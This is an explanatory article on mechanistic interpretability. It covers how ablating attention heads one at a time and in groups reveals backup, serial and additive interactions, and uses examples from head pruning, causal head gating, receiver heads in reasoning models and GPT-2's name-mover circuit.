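# Ablating several attention heads together to test whether a behaviour depends on them

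## What it means to ablate attention heads singly and together

Large language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that each contain several small units, called attention heads, running in parallel. To test whether a behaviour depends on a particular head, a researcher can ablate (disable) that head, run the model again and measure how much of the behaviour is lost. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) loosely compares ablation to knockout experiments in genetics, in which biologists learn what a gene does by studying an organism that lacks it.

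Ablating one attention head is simple, and most of the difficulty starts with two. A behaviour may survive when a researcher disables either of two heads but disappear when both are disabled. Or each head may look essential by itself, even though disabling both does no more damage than disabling one. Single-head tests are misleading in both cases, so researchers also need to ablate heads in groups and compare the damage with what they would expect from the single-head results. This requires some care in defining "disable" and "damage".

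### Heads, the residual stream and the logit difference

A transformer cuts its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long vector of numbers for each token position. That vector is the residual stream. Layers do not overwrite it; they add to it. Leaving out some normalisation steps, the stream after layer ℓ is

$$x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + \sum_h a_{\ell,h} + m_\ell$$

where $a_{\ell,h}$ is the vector that head *h* adds and $m_\ell$ is the vector from the layer's MLP, a small feed-forward network that works on one position at a time. GPT-2 small, the model in many of these experiments, has 12 layers of 12 heads, so 144 heads in all.

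Attention heads move information between positions. Each head uses the residual stream to compute a query for the current position, and a key and a value for every position up to it. How well the query matches each key determines a set of weights, called the attention pattern. The head's output is the weighted average of the values, projected back to the width of the stream. Each head does this independently of the others in its layer. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, argue that this modularity makes targeted interventions possible, because a researcher can switch off one head while the others keep running.

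After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The logit difference is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong answer. For the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", the right answer is "John" and the plausible wrong answer is "Mary". A logit difference of 3 means the model gives "John" about 20 times the probability of "Mary".

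Heads add their outputs to a common stream, and in a transformer without MLPs their effects on the logits nearly add as well. Olsson and colleagues note that the logits there are a sum of one term per head plus a term for the current token, up to a rescaling by the final normalisation. With MLPs, the effects no longer add in this way. In one of their examples, an MLP mechanism takes input from two heads and works reasonably well with either, so removing one head does little.

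### What goes in place of the head's output

Disabling a head means replacing its output A(x) on input x with another value. Zero ablation uses the zero vector, mean ablation uses the average of A over some set of inputs, and resample ablation uses A(x′), the head's output on some other input x′.

Zeroing a head's output can wreck a model even if that output carries no information. A head might add the same large constant to the residual stream whatever the input, and later layers would have adapted to that constant. For this reason, *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) replaces heads' outputs with their means instead. Doing this to the first-layer heads raised the model's squared error only from 0.0001 to 0.0002, so those heads' dependence on the input hardly mattered.

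The result of mean ablation depends on which inputs are averaged. If every prompt in the set calls for a name, the average still carries the information that a name comes next, so the experiment tests only the heads' role in determining which name. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports the argument of Chan and colleagues that zero and mean ablation both take a model too far from activations it could actually produce. Resampling avoids this problem for a single head, but it inserts information specific to another input.

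Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two kinds of harm from ablation. Deletion is the loss of the information the head carried about the input. Spoofing is harm from the replacement itself, which may make the model treat the input as a different one or push it into a state that did not occur in training. To isolate deletion, they search for the constant replacement that does the least damage. For the median component (attention head or MLP) in GPT-2 small on the name-completion task above, this constant did 11.1% as much damage as zeroing, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resampling. By this measure, most of the damage from the standard methods is spoofing.

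*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) offers one way to see why the methods disagree. It uses pairs of prompts with opposite answers and looks at one activation, often a single neuron, that differs between the two. On its scale, +1 is the activation's normal value, −1 is its value on the partner prompt, and 0 is the midpoint, where the activation favours neither answer. Any replacement value can be placed on this scale. If the activation is 3 on one prompt and 1 on its partner, the midpoint is 2, and zeroing the activation puts it at −2, which pushes towards the wrong answer well past the partner's own value. If the two activations are 3 and −1, zeroing puts it at −0.5. The same operation can therefore give different prompts different doses, meaning positions on this scale, without the experimenter choosing them.

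The choice between zeroing a head and replacing its output with its mean can determine the result. In one experiment on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, the experimenter trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a layer's activity into thousands of features. One feature responded to the second occurrence of a repeated word. Zeroing one head in the same layer cut that feature's activity by 57%, but replacing the head's output with its mean over the same 2,000 test sequences raised it by 7%. The zeroing result alone would have suggested that this head drives the feature, yet under mean ablation no head in the layer changed the feature's activity by more than about 14%. The experiment covered one layer of one model, and the exact sizes come from a single run, but the change of sign is hard to attribute to noise.

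Zeroing is still legitimate. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) uses it to test how sensitive a model is to losing a head, without claiming that zero is the only correct replacement. In its pilot on a small reasoning model, the versions of mean ablation that were practical on competition mathematics often barely distinguished one group of five heads from another. A researcher who reports a head's importance must also say what replaced the head.

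A second choice is whether the ablation can change where later heads attend. Ablating an early head changes the residual stream from which later heads compute their queries, keys and values. A full ablation lets all three change. Olsson and colleagues mostly report a pattern-preserving ablation, which takes two runs. They first run the intact model and save every attention pattern. They then run it again with the head's output set to zero and force all heads to use the saved patterns, so only the values that later heads carry can change.

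This matters a good deal for heads that work in sequence. An induction head continues repeated text: if "A B" appeared earlier, it raises the score of B when A appears again. In the simplest form, it finds the right position because an earlier head has copied information about each token to the position after it. If the experiment preserves the attention patterns, ablating that earlier head leaves the induction head attending to the right position, so the experiment misses the dependence between the two. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) found that the full and pattern-preserving methods gave similar results in its models, but the results may still differ for heads that mainly affect where other heads attend.

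### Single, joint and summed effects

Fix one kind of ablation and one measure Y of the behaviour, averaged over a set of prompts, with higher values meaning better performance. Write Y(∅) for the intact model and Y(S) for the model with every head in the group S ablated in the same run. Then:

- the single-head effect of head i is $e_i = Y(\varnothing) - Y(\{i\})$
- the joint effect of the group is $J(S) = Y(\varnothing) - Y(S)$
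- the summed effect is $\sum_{i \in S} e_i$
- the interaction is $I(S) = J(S) - \sum_{i \in S} e_i$

A group of heads is superadditive when the interaction is positive, meaning that ablating the heads together has a larger effect than the sum of their single-head effects. It is subadditive when the interaction is negative. A single-head effect can also be negative, if the head was pushing the model towards the wrong answer.

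For two heads the definition rearranges into something easier to picture:

$$I(A,B) = [\,Y(B) - Y(A,B)\,] - [\,Y(\varnothing) - Y(A)\,]$$

The first bracket is the effect of ablating A when B is already ablated, and the second is the effect of ablating A in the intact model. The interaction is how much ablating B changes the effect of ablating A. Swapping A and B gives the same value. Measuring it takes four runs: intact, with A ablated, with B ablated, and with both ablated.

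Interactions are harder to interpret in larger groups. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove that a joint effect equals the single-head effects plus one interaction term for every pair, every triple and so on up to the whole group. Ten heads give 1,013 interaction terms. I(S) is the total of these terms, so it doesn't show how much each one contributes.

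Some work, such as *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), reports the ratio between the summed effect and the joint effect instead of the difference. A ratio is easier to compare across tasks, but it becomes very large when the single-head effects are close to zero, and those are the cases people most want to find.

### Three invented pairs

Suppose the measure is 1 when the behaviour is intact and 0 when it is gone. Here are three pairs of heads, with invented numbers.

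| Pair | Y intact | without A | without B | without both | summed effect | joint effect | interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup pair | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Serial chain | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Independent heads | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The joint effect is 1 in every row, so a paper that reports only that ablating these two heads together abolishes the behaviour does not show which row describes the heads.

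In the backup pair, either head alone is enough for the behaviour. A researcher who ablated heads one at a time would score both at zero and discard them. Two mechanisms could produce this result. Both heads may supply the answer all the time, with later layers needing only one of them. Or B may contribute little until A is ablated and then compensate, which is a form of self-repair. A researcher can't distinguish these mechanisms from the four runs alone, and would have to check whether B's output changes when A is ablated.

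In the serial chain, A finds some piece of information and B uses it to produce the answer, so removing either head eliminates the whole behaviour. The summed effect of 2 is larger than the whole behaviour because both single-head tests measure the same loss. This can happen even when B is linear. If B simply doubled whatever A supplied, ablating either head would still remove the contribution that runs through both, and the sum would include it twice.

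When heads act independently, the results of ablating each one alone can be trusted to predict the result of ablating them together. Real systems sometimes come close to this. In *Mechanistic Tomography*, Erramilli (2026) fitted a purely additive map to interventions on refusal in Qwen-2.5-7B. After a small calibration, the map explained 98.3% of the variance on held-out interventions, and adding terms for pairs did not detectably improve it.

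An interaction near zero does not prove that the heads in a group are independent, because interactions between different pairs can cancel. A model could contain both the backup pair and the serial chain, with each pair contributing 1 to a total measure of 2. Ablating the four heads singly reduces the measure by 0, 0, 1 and 1, and ablating them all together reduces it by 2. The joint effect equals the sum of the single effects, even though no head is independent of its partner. When a group has more than two heads, it helps to check the pairs as well.

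### Necessary and sufficient

Ablation tests whether a behaviour depends on a component by removing the component and seeing what is lost. The opposite experiment restores the component, or keeps only that component, to test whether it is enough to produce the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe both experiments with a pair of prompts, a clean one on which the behaviour occurs and a corrupted one on which it doesn't. Copying activations from the corrupted run into the clean run tests necessity and amounts to resample ablation, while copying in the other direction tests sufficiency. They stress that the two experiments are not symmetric and that neither result implies the other.

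The backup pair shows why. Neither head is necessary, because the other compensates when it is ablated, but each is sufficient, because restoring either one to a corrupted run brings the answer back. The forum post *how to think about activation patching* makes the same point about circuits of the form "A or B", and adds that where many heads carry the same information, restoring any one of them may have a large effect even if that head isn't needed. Ablating both heads together also shows that the behaviour depends on the pair, even though neither head is necessary on its own.

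When components form a chain, tests of necessity and sufficiency can give different results. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a hypothetical model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by making "Prize" more likely. Ablation shows that both are necessary. If we instead start from random words and restore clean values one at a time, restoring the neuron's output is enough, because that output already includes what the head supplied. Restoring the head's output is not enough, because the neuron also needs "Peace", which is still missing. A sufficiency test therefore favours components late in the chain, and used alone it would miss the head.

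In the stricter "keep only this" test, the researcher ablates everything outside a proposed group and checks whether the behaviour survives. A group can pass the ablation test but fail this one if it depends on components outside the group. The reverse can happen if a backup outside the group takes over when the group is ablated. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore requires several kinds of evidence before calling something a circuit: restoring it should bring the behaviour back, ablating it should destroy the behaviour, and the effect should carry over to held-out examples.

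Joint ablation also doesn't show that every head in a group contributes to the behaviour. If ablating heads A and B destroys a behaviour, then ablating A, B and a third, idle head normally destroys it too, so the group of three also passes the test of necessity. The group of all the heads in a model would usually pass this test for any behaviour.

### The same two heads on different scales

Everything so far took the measure Y as given. Whether effects add up depends on it, sometimes completely.

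If two heads each contribute 1 logit to a margin of 1.5 in favour of the right answer, ablating one reduces the margin to 0.5 and the model still answers correctly. Ablating both reduces it to −0.5, so the model answers incorrectly. The table shows the model with neither, one or both heads ablated on four scales, assuming only two answers are possible.

| Measure | intact | one head ablated | both ablated | summed effect | joint effect | interaction |
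|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Probability of right answer | 0.818 | 0.622 | 0.378 | 0.390 | 0.440 | +0.050 |
| Log-probability of right answer | −0.201 | −0.474 | −0.974 | 0.545 | 0.773 | +0.227 |
| Correct (1) or wrong (0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |

The heads' effects on the logits are exactly additive. Their effects on accuracy look like those of a backup pair, 0 for each head alone and 1 for both together, although neither head compensates for the other. The flip rate, the share of prompts on which the top answer changes, gives the same result here. This happens because ablating one head reduces the correct answer's logit margin but leaves it positive, while ablating both makes it negative.

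If the same two heads process a prompt with a margin of 0.5, ablating either one makes the answer wrong, and ablating both also makes it wrong. Measured by accuracy, each single ablation has an effect of 1 and so does the joint ablation, as in a serial chain. In a test set with equal numbers of both kinds of prompt, each single ablation lowers accuracy by 50 points and the joint ablation lowers it by 100, so the interaction is zero. The results differ only because the prompts have different margins, since the heads do the same thing in every case.

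Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove a general bound on this interaction for one component and the paths that run around it. The interaction is at most the product of how far the component moves, how far the paths move, and how sharply the measure curves as a function of the residual stream. If the measure is linear in the stream, the interaction is zero. Accuracy is far from linear, since it is flat almost everywhere and jumps at zero margin. Large interventions make the problem worse. Erramilli derives a bound on the gap between a linear prediction and the measured response, and one part of the bound grows with the size of the intervention, which is usually larger when ablating five heads than when ablating one.

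The logit difference is closer to the scale on which heads add, so it is a better measure for detecting interactions. It is not fully linear either, because the final normalisation divides by the overall size of the residual stream. Olsson and colleagues warn that when two heads do similar things, this rescaling can mask the importance of each.

Some interactions keep their sign on any scale that preserves the order of scores. The backup pair takes only two values, 1 with at least one head present and 0 with neither, so on any such scale the single effects stay at zero and the joint effect stays positive. The serial chain's interaction stays negative for the same reason. Therefore, if ablating either of two heads alone leaves the logit difference unchanged but ablating both lowers it, the superadditivity is not a product of the scale. The same pattern in accuracy doesn't establish superadditivity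 in logits, because accuracy discards the margin. A study loses the same information whenever it records only whether an effect passed a threshold.

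## Removing heads in growing numbers

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed heads from a model that translated English into French. Its encoder, the part that read the English sentence, had six layers of 16 heads. Michel and colleagues set the output of each of these 96 heads to zero, one at a time, and scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. The intact model scored 36.05. Only eight of the 96 removals changed the score significantly (at p < 0.01), and four of those improved it. The most damaging removal lowered the score by 0.53.

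Going by these results alone, almost all of the encoder's heads look dispensable. Michel and colleagues then removed increasing numbers of heads from this model and from BERT, a 144-head language model they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

They couldn't try every group, since 96 heads have about 8 × 10²⁸ subsets, so they ranked the heads by a cheap score. Give each head h a mask ξ that multiplies its output, equal to 1 normally and 0 when the head is gone. The score is

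$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x \left| \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h} \right|$$

Each head's score is the absolute rate at which the loss on an example changes as the head is first turned down, averaged over examples. Without the absolute value, the effects of a head that helps on some examples and hurts on others would cancel out. One forward and one backward pass per batch are enough to score every head. The scores were rescaled within each layer, and the lowest-scoring heads across the whole model were then removed, 10% at a time.

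The translation model could lose about 20% of its heads, and BERT about 40%, before performance noticeably suffered. Removing more heads made performance drop sharply. On some other tasks, BERT could lose 50% or 60% of its heads. Ranking heads by the measured effect of removing each one alone gave worse results than ranking them by the gradient score, probably because most of those effects were too small to distinguish from noise.

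The flat stretch at the start of the curve develops during training. When Michel and colleagues tested a smaller German-to-English model after one or two passes through the training data, its BLEU score fell linearly with the number of heads removed. From the tenth pass onwards, they could remove up to 40% of the heads and keep 85–90% of the score.

Translation quality collapsed when more than 60% of the heads were removed from the encoder-decoder attention, which lets the decoder use the English sentence. The model still scored around 30 BLEU after losing 80% of the heads in either the encoder's self-attention or the decoder's. The largest drop came from the last encoder-decoder attention layer, where keeping only the best head lowered the score by 13.56 BLEU. The drop was 18.89 BLEU when the head was chosen on one year's test set and scored on another's.

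### Why harmless removals add up to damage

Removing 80% of the encoder's attention heads together lowered the score by about 6 BLEU. The 96 single-head results for the encoder add up to a gain of about 2.6 BLEU, so removing every head would improve the translations if the heads acted independently. The results for only the heads whose removal hurt add up to a loss of about 2.6 BLEU, which is the largest loss that any set of heads could sum to. The joint effect is therefore well above the summed effect for any choice of heads making up that 80%.

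This can happen with or without an interaction between heads. In this experiment, a loss of 0.1 BLEU would not have counted as significant, but 60 such losses would add up to 6 BLEU even if no head depended on another. Such accumulation can't be the main explanation here, because the measured losses are too small in total, but it could be in any study that reports only which heads reached significance.

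A head may be dispensable only while certain others are present. This happens in BERT at the level of whole layers. Michel and colleagues could reduce any one of its 12 layers to a single head without a significant loss of accuracy, but doing so in all 12 at once would remove 132 of the 144 heads, far past the point where performance collapses.

*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) offers a simple explanation for the shape of the curve, based on a mathematical model of attention in which H heads learn to detect F hidden features of the input. When there are more heads than features, about H − F heads can be removed without hurting performance much, as long as roughly one head per feature remains.

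In an invented example, six heads cover three features, with two heads on each feature. Removing any single head has no effect. Removing three heads is harmless only if they come from three different pairs, which is true of eight of the 20 possible sets, so a random choice does damage 60% of the time. Removing a fourth head always does damage. An experimenter who chose the heads carefully would see a flat curve up to three heads and then a fall, but careless choices could produce a fall at two. Because the single-head effects are all zero, they can't be used to identify which three heads are safe to remove.

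### Choosing which heads go together

The simplest approach is to rank the heads once, in the intact model, and choose a cutoff for which ones to remove. Michel and colleagues call their procedure iterative, but they describe sorting the heads once and then working through the list. In the six-head example, all six heads tie when ranked by their single-head effects, so a cutoff among them would select heads arbitrarily.

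Ranking again after every removal fixes this. Once one head of a pair is gone, the other's effect rises from zero to one, so the procedure keeps it. *Greedy-Gnorm* (2026) argues for recomputing in general, because removing a head shifts the gradients and internal representations and makes scores from the intact model outdated. Recomputing takes more computation. Measuring single-head effects once for 96 heads takes 96 ablated runs, but re-measuring the remaining heads after each removal until none are left takes 4,656 in total.

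Re-ranking is just as useful for the opposite purpose, finding the heads a behaviour depends on, where the researcher removes heads from the top of the list. A backup head ranks near the bottom of the original list and rises only after the researcher removes the head it backs up. A group chosen from the top of the original list will usually miss the backup head, so the behaviour may survive the joint ablation.

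Re-ranking still can't undo an early mistake. *SlimLLM* (2025) addresses this by swapping heads in and out of the removed set, searching for the set whose removal keeps the output most similar to the original. Another option is to include interactions between heads in the score itself. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) ranks GPT-2's heads by a pairwise version of the Shapley value, a way of dividing credit among players who affect each other's results. When more than about 12% of heads were removed, removing the lowest-ranked ones did less harm than removing random ones. Below that, random removal was sometimes better. This makes sense if removing most small groups does little harm, since a good ranking then has little to improve on.

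The stopping rule also matters. *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* (2020) removes 10% of the heads and one MLP at a time as long as the score stays at least 90% of the full model's. Removing a group found this way counts as harmless by that standard because the group was chosen to meet it, so the result needs to be checked on held-out data.

### Learning a gate for every head at once

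An optimiser can select the whole group of heads at once, without ranking them. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) multiplied each head's output in a translation model by a gate, then continued training the model with a penalty on the number of open gates. A plain count has no useful gradient, so they made each gate random during training and penalised the sum of the gates' probabilities of being open. The gates ended up almost fully open or almost fully closed, and raising the penalty closed more of them.

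On a standard English-to-Russian dataset, removing 38 of the encoder's 48 heads lowered the BLEU score by 0.15. On film and television subtitles, removing 44 of the 48 lowered it by 0.25.

By contrast, the earlier translation model lost about 6 BLEU when roughly the same share of its encoder heads were removed. The two experiments used different models, language pairs and methods of choosing heads, but the more important difference is that Voita and colleagues kept training the encoder's weights while the gates closed. They froze the decoder so that the lost functions could not move there, but functions still moved between encoder heads. Some heads that had tracked neighbouring words began to track grammatical relations too. The experiment therefore shows that a translation model can manage with ten encoder heads after it has adapted, but not that the original model was using only ten.

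The same caution applies to *Understanding Multi-Head Attention in Abstractive Summarization* (Baan, ter Hoeve and colleagues, 2019). In their news summariser, ablating any single head did not significantly change the main quality score, except for one head trained specifically to copy words from the article. When they used learned gates and further training to remove 34 of 64 heads, the score fell only from 38.76 to 38.67.

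In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) removed this ambiguity by freezing the model and training only the gates. They tested four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. For each task, they fitted the gates twice from the same starting point, once with a slight pressure to open and once with a slight pressure to close. A head is "facilitating" if its gate stays open in both fits, which means the task depends on it. A head is "interfering" if its gate stays closed in both, which means it hurts performance on the task. If the gate opens or closes according to the pressure, the head is "irrelevant".

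These labels depend on which other gates are open. Suppose two heads back each other up, so that ablating either one alone has no effect. When the method pushes gates to close, one of the two closes and the other has to stay open. The method then labels the first head irrelevant and the second facilitating. Which head gets which label may depend on the random initialization.

Across ten random starts and all tasks, 84% of heads were facilitating or interfering at least once, but far fewer kept the same role every time. On grammar tasks, 68–73% of heads were facilitating in at least one fit, but only 0.7–1.5% were in all ten. Roles were more consistent in mathematics, where 18–38% of heads were facilitating every time. Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain several small sets of heads, with little overlap, each of which is enough for the task. Some of the variation could come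 from imperfect fitting, but their ablation check gave the predicted results. When they removed heads one after another from a gated model, removing facilitating heads lowered the probability of the right answer, removing irrelevant ones left it about the same, and removing interfering ones raised it until those heads ran out.

One fit finds one group of heads that is sufficient for the behaviour. Ablating that group in the intact model may have little effect if another group can produce the behaviour without it. Fitting several times and comparing the groups is an easy way to check for alternatives.

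### Keeping one head instead of removing one

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) compared two opposite ablations on one small model in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* The model had two attention layers and no MLPs, and its task was to label images. Each prompt contained two images with randomly assigned labels, followed by a third image of the same kind as one of them. The model had to find the matching image and copy its label, which is what an induction head does. It was right 99.99% of the time, and all eight heads in its second layer behaved like induction heads to some degree.

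Removing any one of these heads had almost no visible effect, except that removing Head 3, the strongest, lowered performance by a percentage point or two.

Singh and colleagues then switched off all but one head in the second layer. Head 3 alone reached about 98% accuracy. Several other heads also did well alone, and those that attended more strongly to the correct label tended to be more accurate. The seven weaker heads together also reached about 98%, so removing one head at a time had hidden their contributions.

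They call the heads additive, meaning that the heads' contributions combine to solve the task. But the effects on accuracy are far from additive as defined earlier. Removing Head 3 lowers accuracy by about two points, and removing the other seven together also lowers it by about two, so if the effects were independent, removing all eight would lower it by about four. Yet these heads account for nearly all of the model's ability to do the task, so without them it should do little better than guessing. The gap may come from the accuracy scale alone, so it is not evidence of self-repair.

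Singh and colleagues warn that relying only on removal can lead researchers to dismiss parts of a network that have a function. The keep-one test, like other tests of sufficiency, can underestimate heads that work in sequence. It worked here because the first layer was left intact and still supplied the input the induction heads need.

### Reading a curve of damage against heads removed

Many studies now plot performance as heads go one after another. Let S₀ be the empty group and Sₖ the first k heads in some order. The drop at step k is

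$$Y(S_{k-1}) - Y(S_k)$$

The drop at step k is the effect of removing head k when the previous k − 1 heads are already gone. The drops add up to the joint effect in any order, but each head's share depends on when it is removed. If two heads back each other up, removing the first appears to have no effect, and the whole drop comes when the second is removed. A steep step in the curve is therefore not enough to identify an important head.

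Removing heads in several different orders is more informative than using only one. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) removes heads from the top of a ranking, from the bottom, and in random order, scoring each model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. If the ranking reflects how much the heads matter for the task, removing heads from one end should lower the score more than removing the same number from the other.

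The same heads can also rank highly on two measures. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compares induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a summary of the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. Before ablating one kind, it excludes heads in the top 2% for the other. Without this step, the shared heads could make both groups look important.

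*Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) builds its random reference from five shuffled lists of all the heads. Each list produces a whole curve, so if a crucial head is removed early, the results look bad at every later point on that curve. The plot may therefore show dozens of points that come from only five independent draws. The lists also control for the number of heads removed but not for their layers. All the curves meet at the far right, where every head has been removed, so differences between removal orders can appear only before that point.

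### Receiver heads in a reasoning model

Reasoning models write out long chains of steps before answering. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that focus on a few earlier sentences in such a chain. For each head, they measured how much attention every sentence received from sentences at least four places later. They computed the kurtosis of those values, which is high when a few sentences receive far more attention than the rest. They called the high-kurtosis heads "receiver heads".

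To test whether R1-Distill-Qwen-14B needed its receiver heads, they ablated the top 128, 256 or 512 of the model's 1,920 heads. They ran 32 mathematics problems 16 times each, choosing problems that the intact model solved between 10% and 90% of the time so that accuracy could rise or fall. For comparison, they ablated the same number of randomly chosen non-receiver heads in each layer, matching by layer because receiver heads are more common in late layers.

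| Heads ablated | Share of all heads | Accuracy without receiver heads | Accuracy without matched heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| 128 | 7% | no significant change | no significant change |
| 256 | 13% | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 | 27% | 27.7% | 37.3% |

Bogdan and colleagues give no accuracies for 128 heads and report only that neither group differed significantly from the baseline. The baseline's 95% confidence interval runs from 56.0% to 72.1%, so a loss of several points could have gone undetected.

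Removing 512 receiver heads caused a drop of 36.4 points, from 64% to 28%, while removing 512 matched heads caused a drop of 26.8 points. The 9.6-point gap (p = 0.02) stayed about the same after excluding responses that had not reached an answer by 16,384 tokens. This is decent evidence that receiver heads matter more than the matched heads. But the drop from removing matched heads was still about three quarters as large, and the ratio is nearly the same at 256 heads. Without this comparison, the fall from 64% to 28% would look like much stronger evidence about receiver heads than it is.

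Both curves also steepen as more heads are ablated. Ablating the first 256 receiver heads lowered accuracy by 15.3 points, and ablating the next 256 lowered it by another 21.1, even though the later heads had lower kurtosis. For the matched heads, the drops were 11.4 and 15.4 points. The steepening is therefore not specific to receiver heads, and part of it may again come from the accuracy scale. The experiment did not include single-head effects, so their sum cannot be compared with these totals.

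Bogdan and colleagues suggest that many heads had to be removed because a long chain of reasoning gives the model many chances to correct errors and compensate. That may be right, but a large number is not always necessary. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a 40.6% drop on GSM8K after zeroing just five selected heads in Llama-3.1-8B. Replacing their outputs with averages gave a 36.3% drop, and zeroing five random heads gave about 6%. The two studies used different models and problems, so their results are not directly comparable. Still, the selection method probably explains much of the difference, because those five heads were chosen for mathematics, while the receiver heads were chosen by the shape of their attention.

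### When a layer runs out of heads to compare

Overlap between the receiver heads and the comparison group in some layers weakens the 512-head comparison. Each layer of this model has 40 heads. If 24 of them (60%) are receiver heads, only 16 others remain, too few for a matched group of 24 with no overlap. In layers like this, Bogdan and colleagues instead ablated the heads with the lowest kurtosis. In this example, those would be all 16 non-receiver heads and eight receiver heads, so a third of the layer's comparison group would come from the group under test.

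The overlap probably makes the two groups' effects more alike, which would understate the importance of receiver heads. The comparison group is also no longer random in these layers, because it consists of the heads with the most evenly spread attention. If such heads are especially useful or especially useless for mathematics, the comparison is biased in a direction that the accuracies don't reveal.

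As the group grows, possible comparison sets become scarce even before they have to overlap with it. In a layer with 40 heads, a group of 10 leaves about 30 million possible comparison sets of 10 among the remaining heads, but a group of 20 leaves only one set of 20. With only one set, the experimenter can't estimate how much the result varies between random draws in that layer.

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) ablates an even larger group, 443 of the 1,024 heads in Pythia-2.8B, and its results show how much the choice of comparison can matter. Ablating the group destroyed 97.1% of the model's gain from repeated text. The group included more than half of the heads in 17 layers, so a layer-matched comparison group had to share 222 heads with it. Ablating that comparison group destroyed 90.5% of the gain, while ablating a group of the same size drawn only from the remaining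 heads, without regard to layer, destroyed 2.9%.

Half of the layer-matched heads belonged to the group under test, so the 90.5% does not establish that ablating almost any heads from those layers would have a similar effect. The comparison that gave 2.9% varied the layers as well as the heads, so it does not establish that the behaviour depends almost entirely on the group. Testing a smaller group, with no more than a quarter of the heads in any layer, would leave enough heads to draw several separate comparisons from the same layers.

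## Name-mover heads and their backups in GPT-2 small

In the indirect object identification task, a model should complete a prompt such as "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 small does this in *Interpretability in the Wild*, and found that when they disabled the heads that supply the answer, other heads supplied it instead. They built their prompts from 15 sentence templates, filled with random names, places and objects. Over 100,000 prompts, the correct name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the other name's, and it was the higher of the two 99.3% of the time.

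One way to solve the task is to find the names, drop the one that occurs twice and output the other. The 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues describe roughly follows these steps. At the second "John", several heads attend to the first and write a signal that the name is a repeat. At the last word, four "S-inhibition" heads (S for subject) use this signal to change the queries of later heads, so that those heads attend less to "John". Three "name movers" then attend mainly to "Mary" and copy it into the prediction.

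The name movers are heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer.head, both counted from zero). Wang and colleagues found them by measuring each head's direct effect on the logits, which is the part of its influence that doesn't pass through other heads. They changed the head's output only along its direct route to the logits and held the other heads at their original outputs. To check that name movers copy names, they calculated what each would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five predicted tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

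Heads 10.7 and 11.10 also attend to names, but they lower the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues call them negative name movers and speculate that they keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

### Knocking out the name movers

Wang and colleagues then ablated all three name movers at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. They used mean ablation, averaging over sentences with the same template but three unrelated names, so that the ablation removed only the information about which name to predict.

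When Wang and colleagues measured direct effects again in the ablated model, heads that had contributed little before were now the main contributors. They gave the label "backup name movers" to the eight heads outside the circuit's other groups whose effect exceeded 2%, a cutoff they call arbitrary. Four of the eight behave much like name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, and two attend mainly to the subject. The negative name movers lowered the correct name's score less than before, and one of them, head 10.7, began to raise it.

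A test that keeps only the circuit's heads would have missed the backups. A smaller circuit without the backups and negative name movers came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, while the 26-head circuit fell short by 0.46. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested completeness by removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model and checking whether performance changed in the same way. The smaller circuit failed this test when they removed the name movers, because the full model still had its backups. The 26-head circuit also failed when they searched for the most damaging comparisons. For some sets of heads, the circuit and the model differed by as much as 3.09 logits. Heads outside the 26 must therefore matter a good deal once those sets are removed, so the eight documented backups are unlikely to be the only ones.

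### Three heads, eight heads and all eleven

The 2026 experiments on conditional co-ablation, a method for finding backup heads, compare joint effects with summed effects for these two groups. They use zero ablation and a single sentence template, with 96 prompts for each of four random seeds. The intact model's logit difference on these prompts is 2.57.

| Heads ablated | Summed effect | Joint effect | Interaction |
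|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 | −0.02 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 | −0.07 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 | +0.63 |

Neither group looks important by itself. Ablating the name movers together reduces the logit difference by 11%, and ablating the backups together reduces it by 12%, both slightly less than the sum of the single-head effects. The effects are superadditive only when both groups are ablated. Ablating the backups lowers the logit difference by 0.30 when the name movers are present and by 1.02 when they are not. The experimenters describe a random group of the same size as approximately additive but give no figures.

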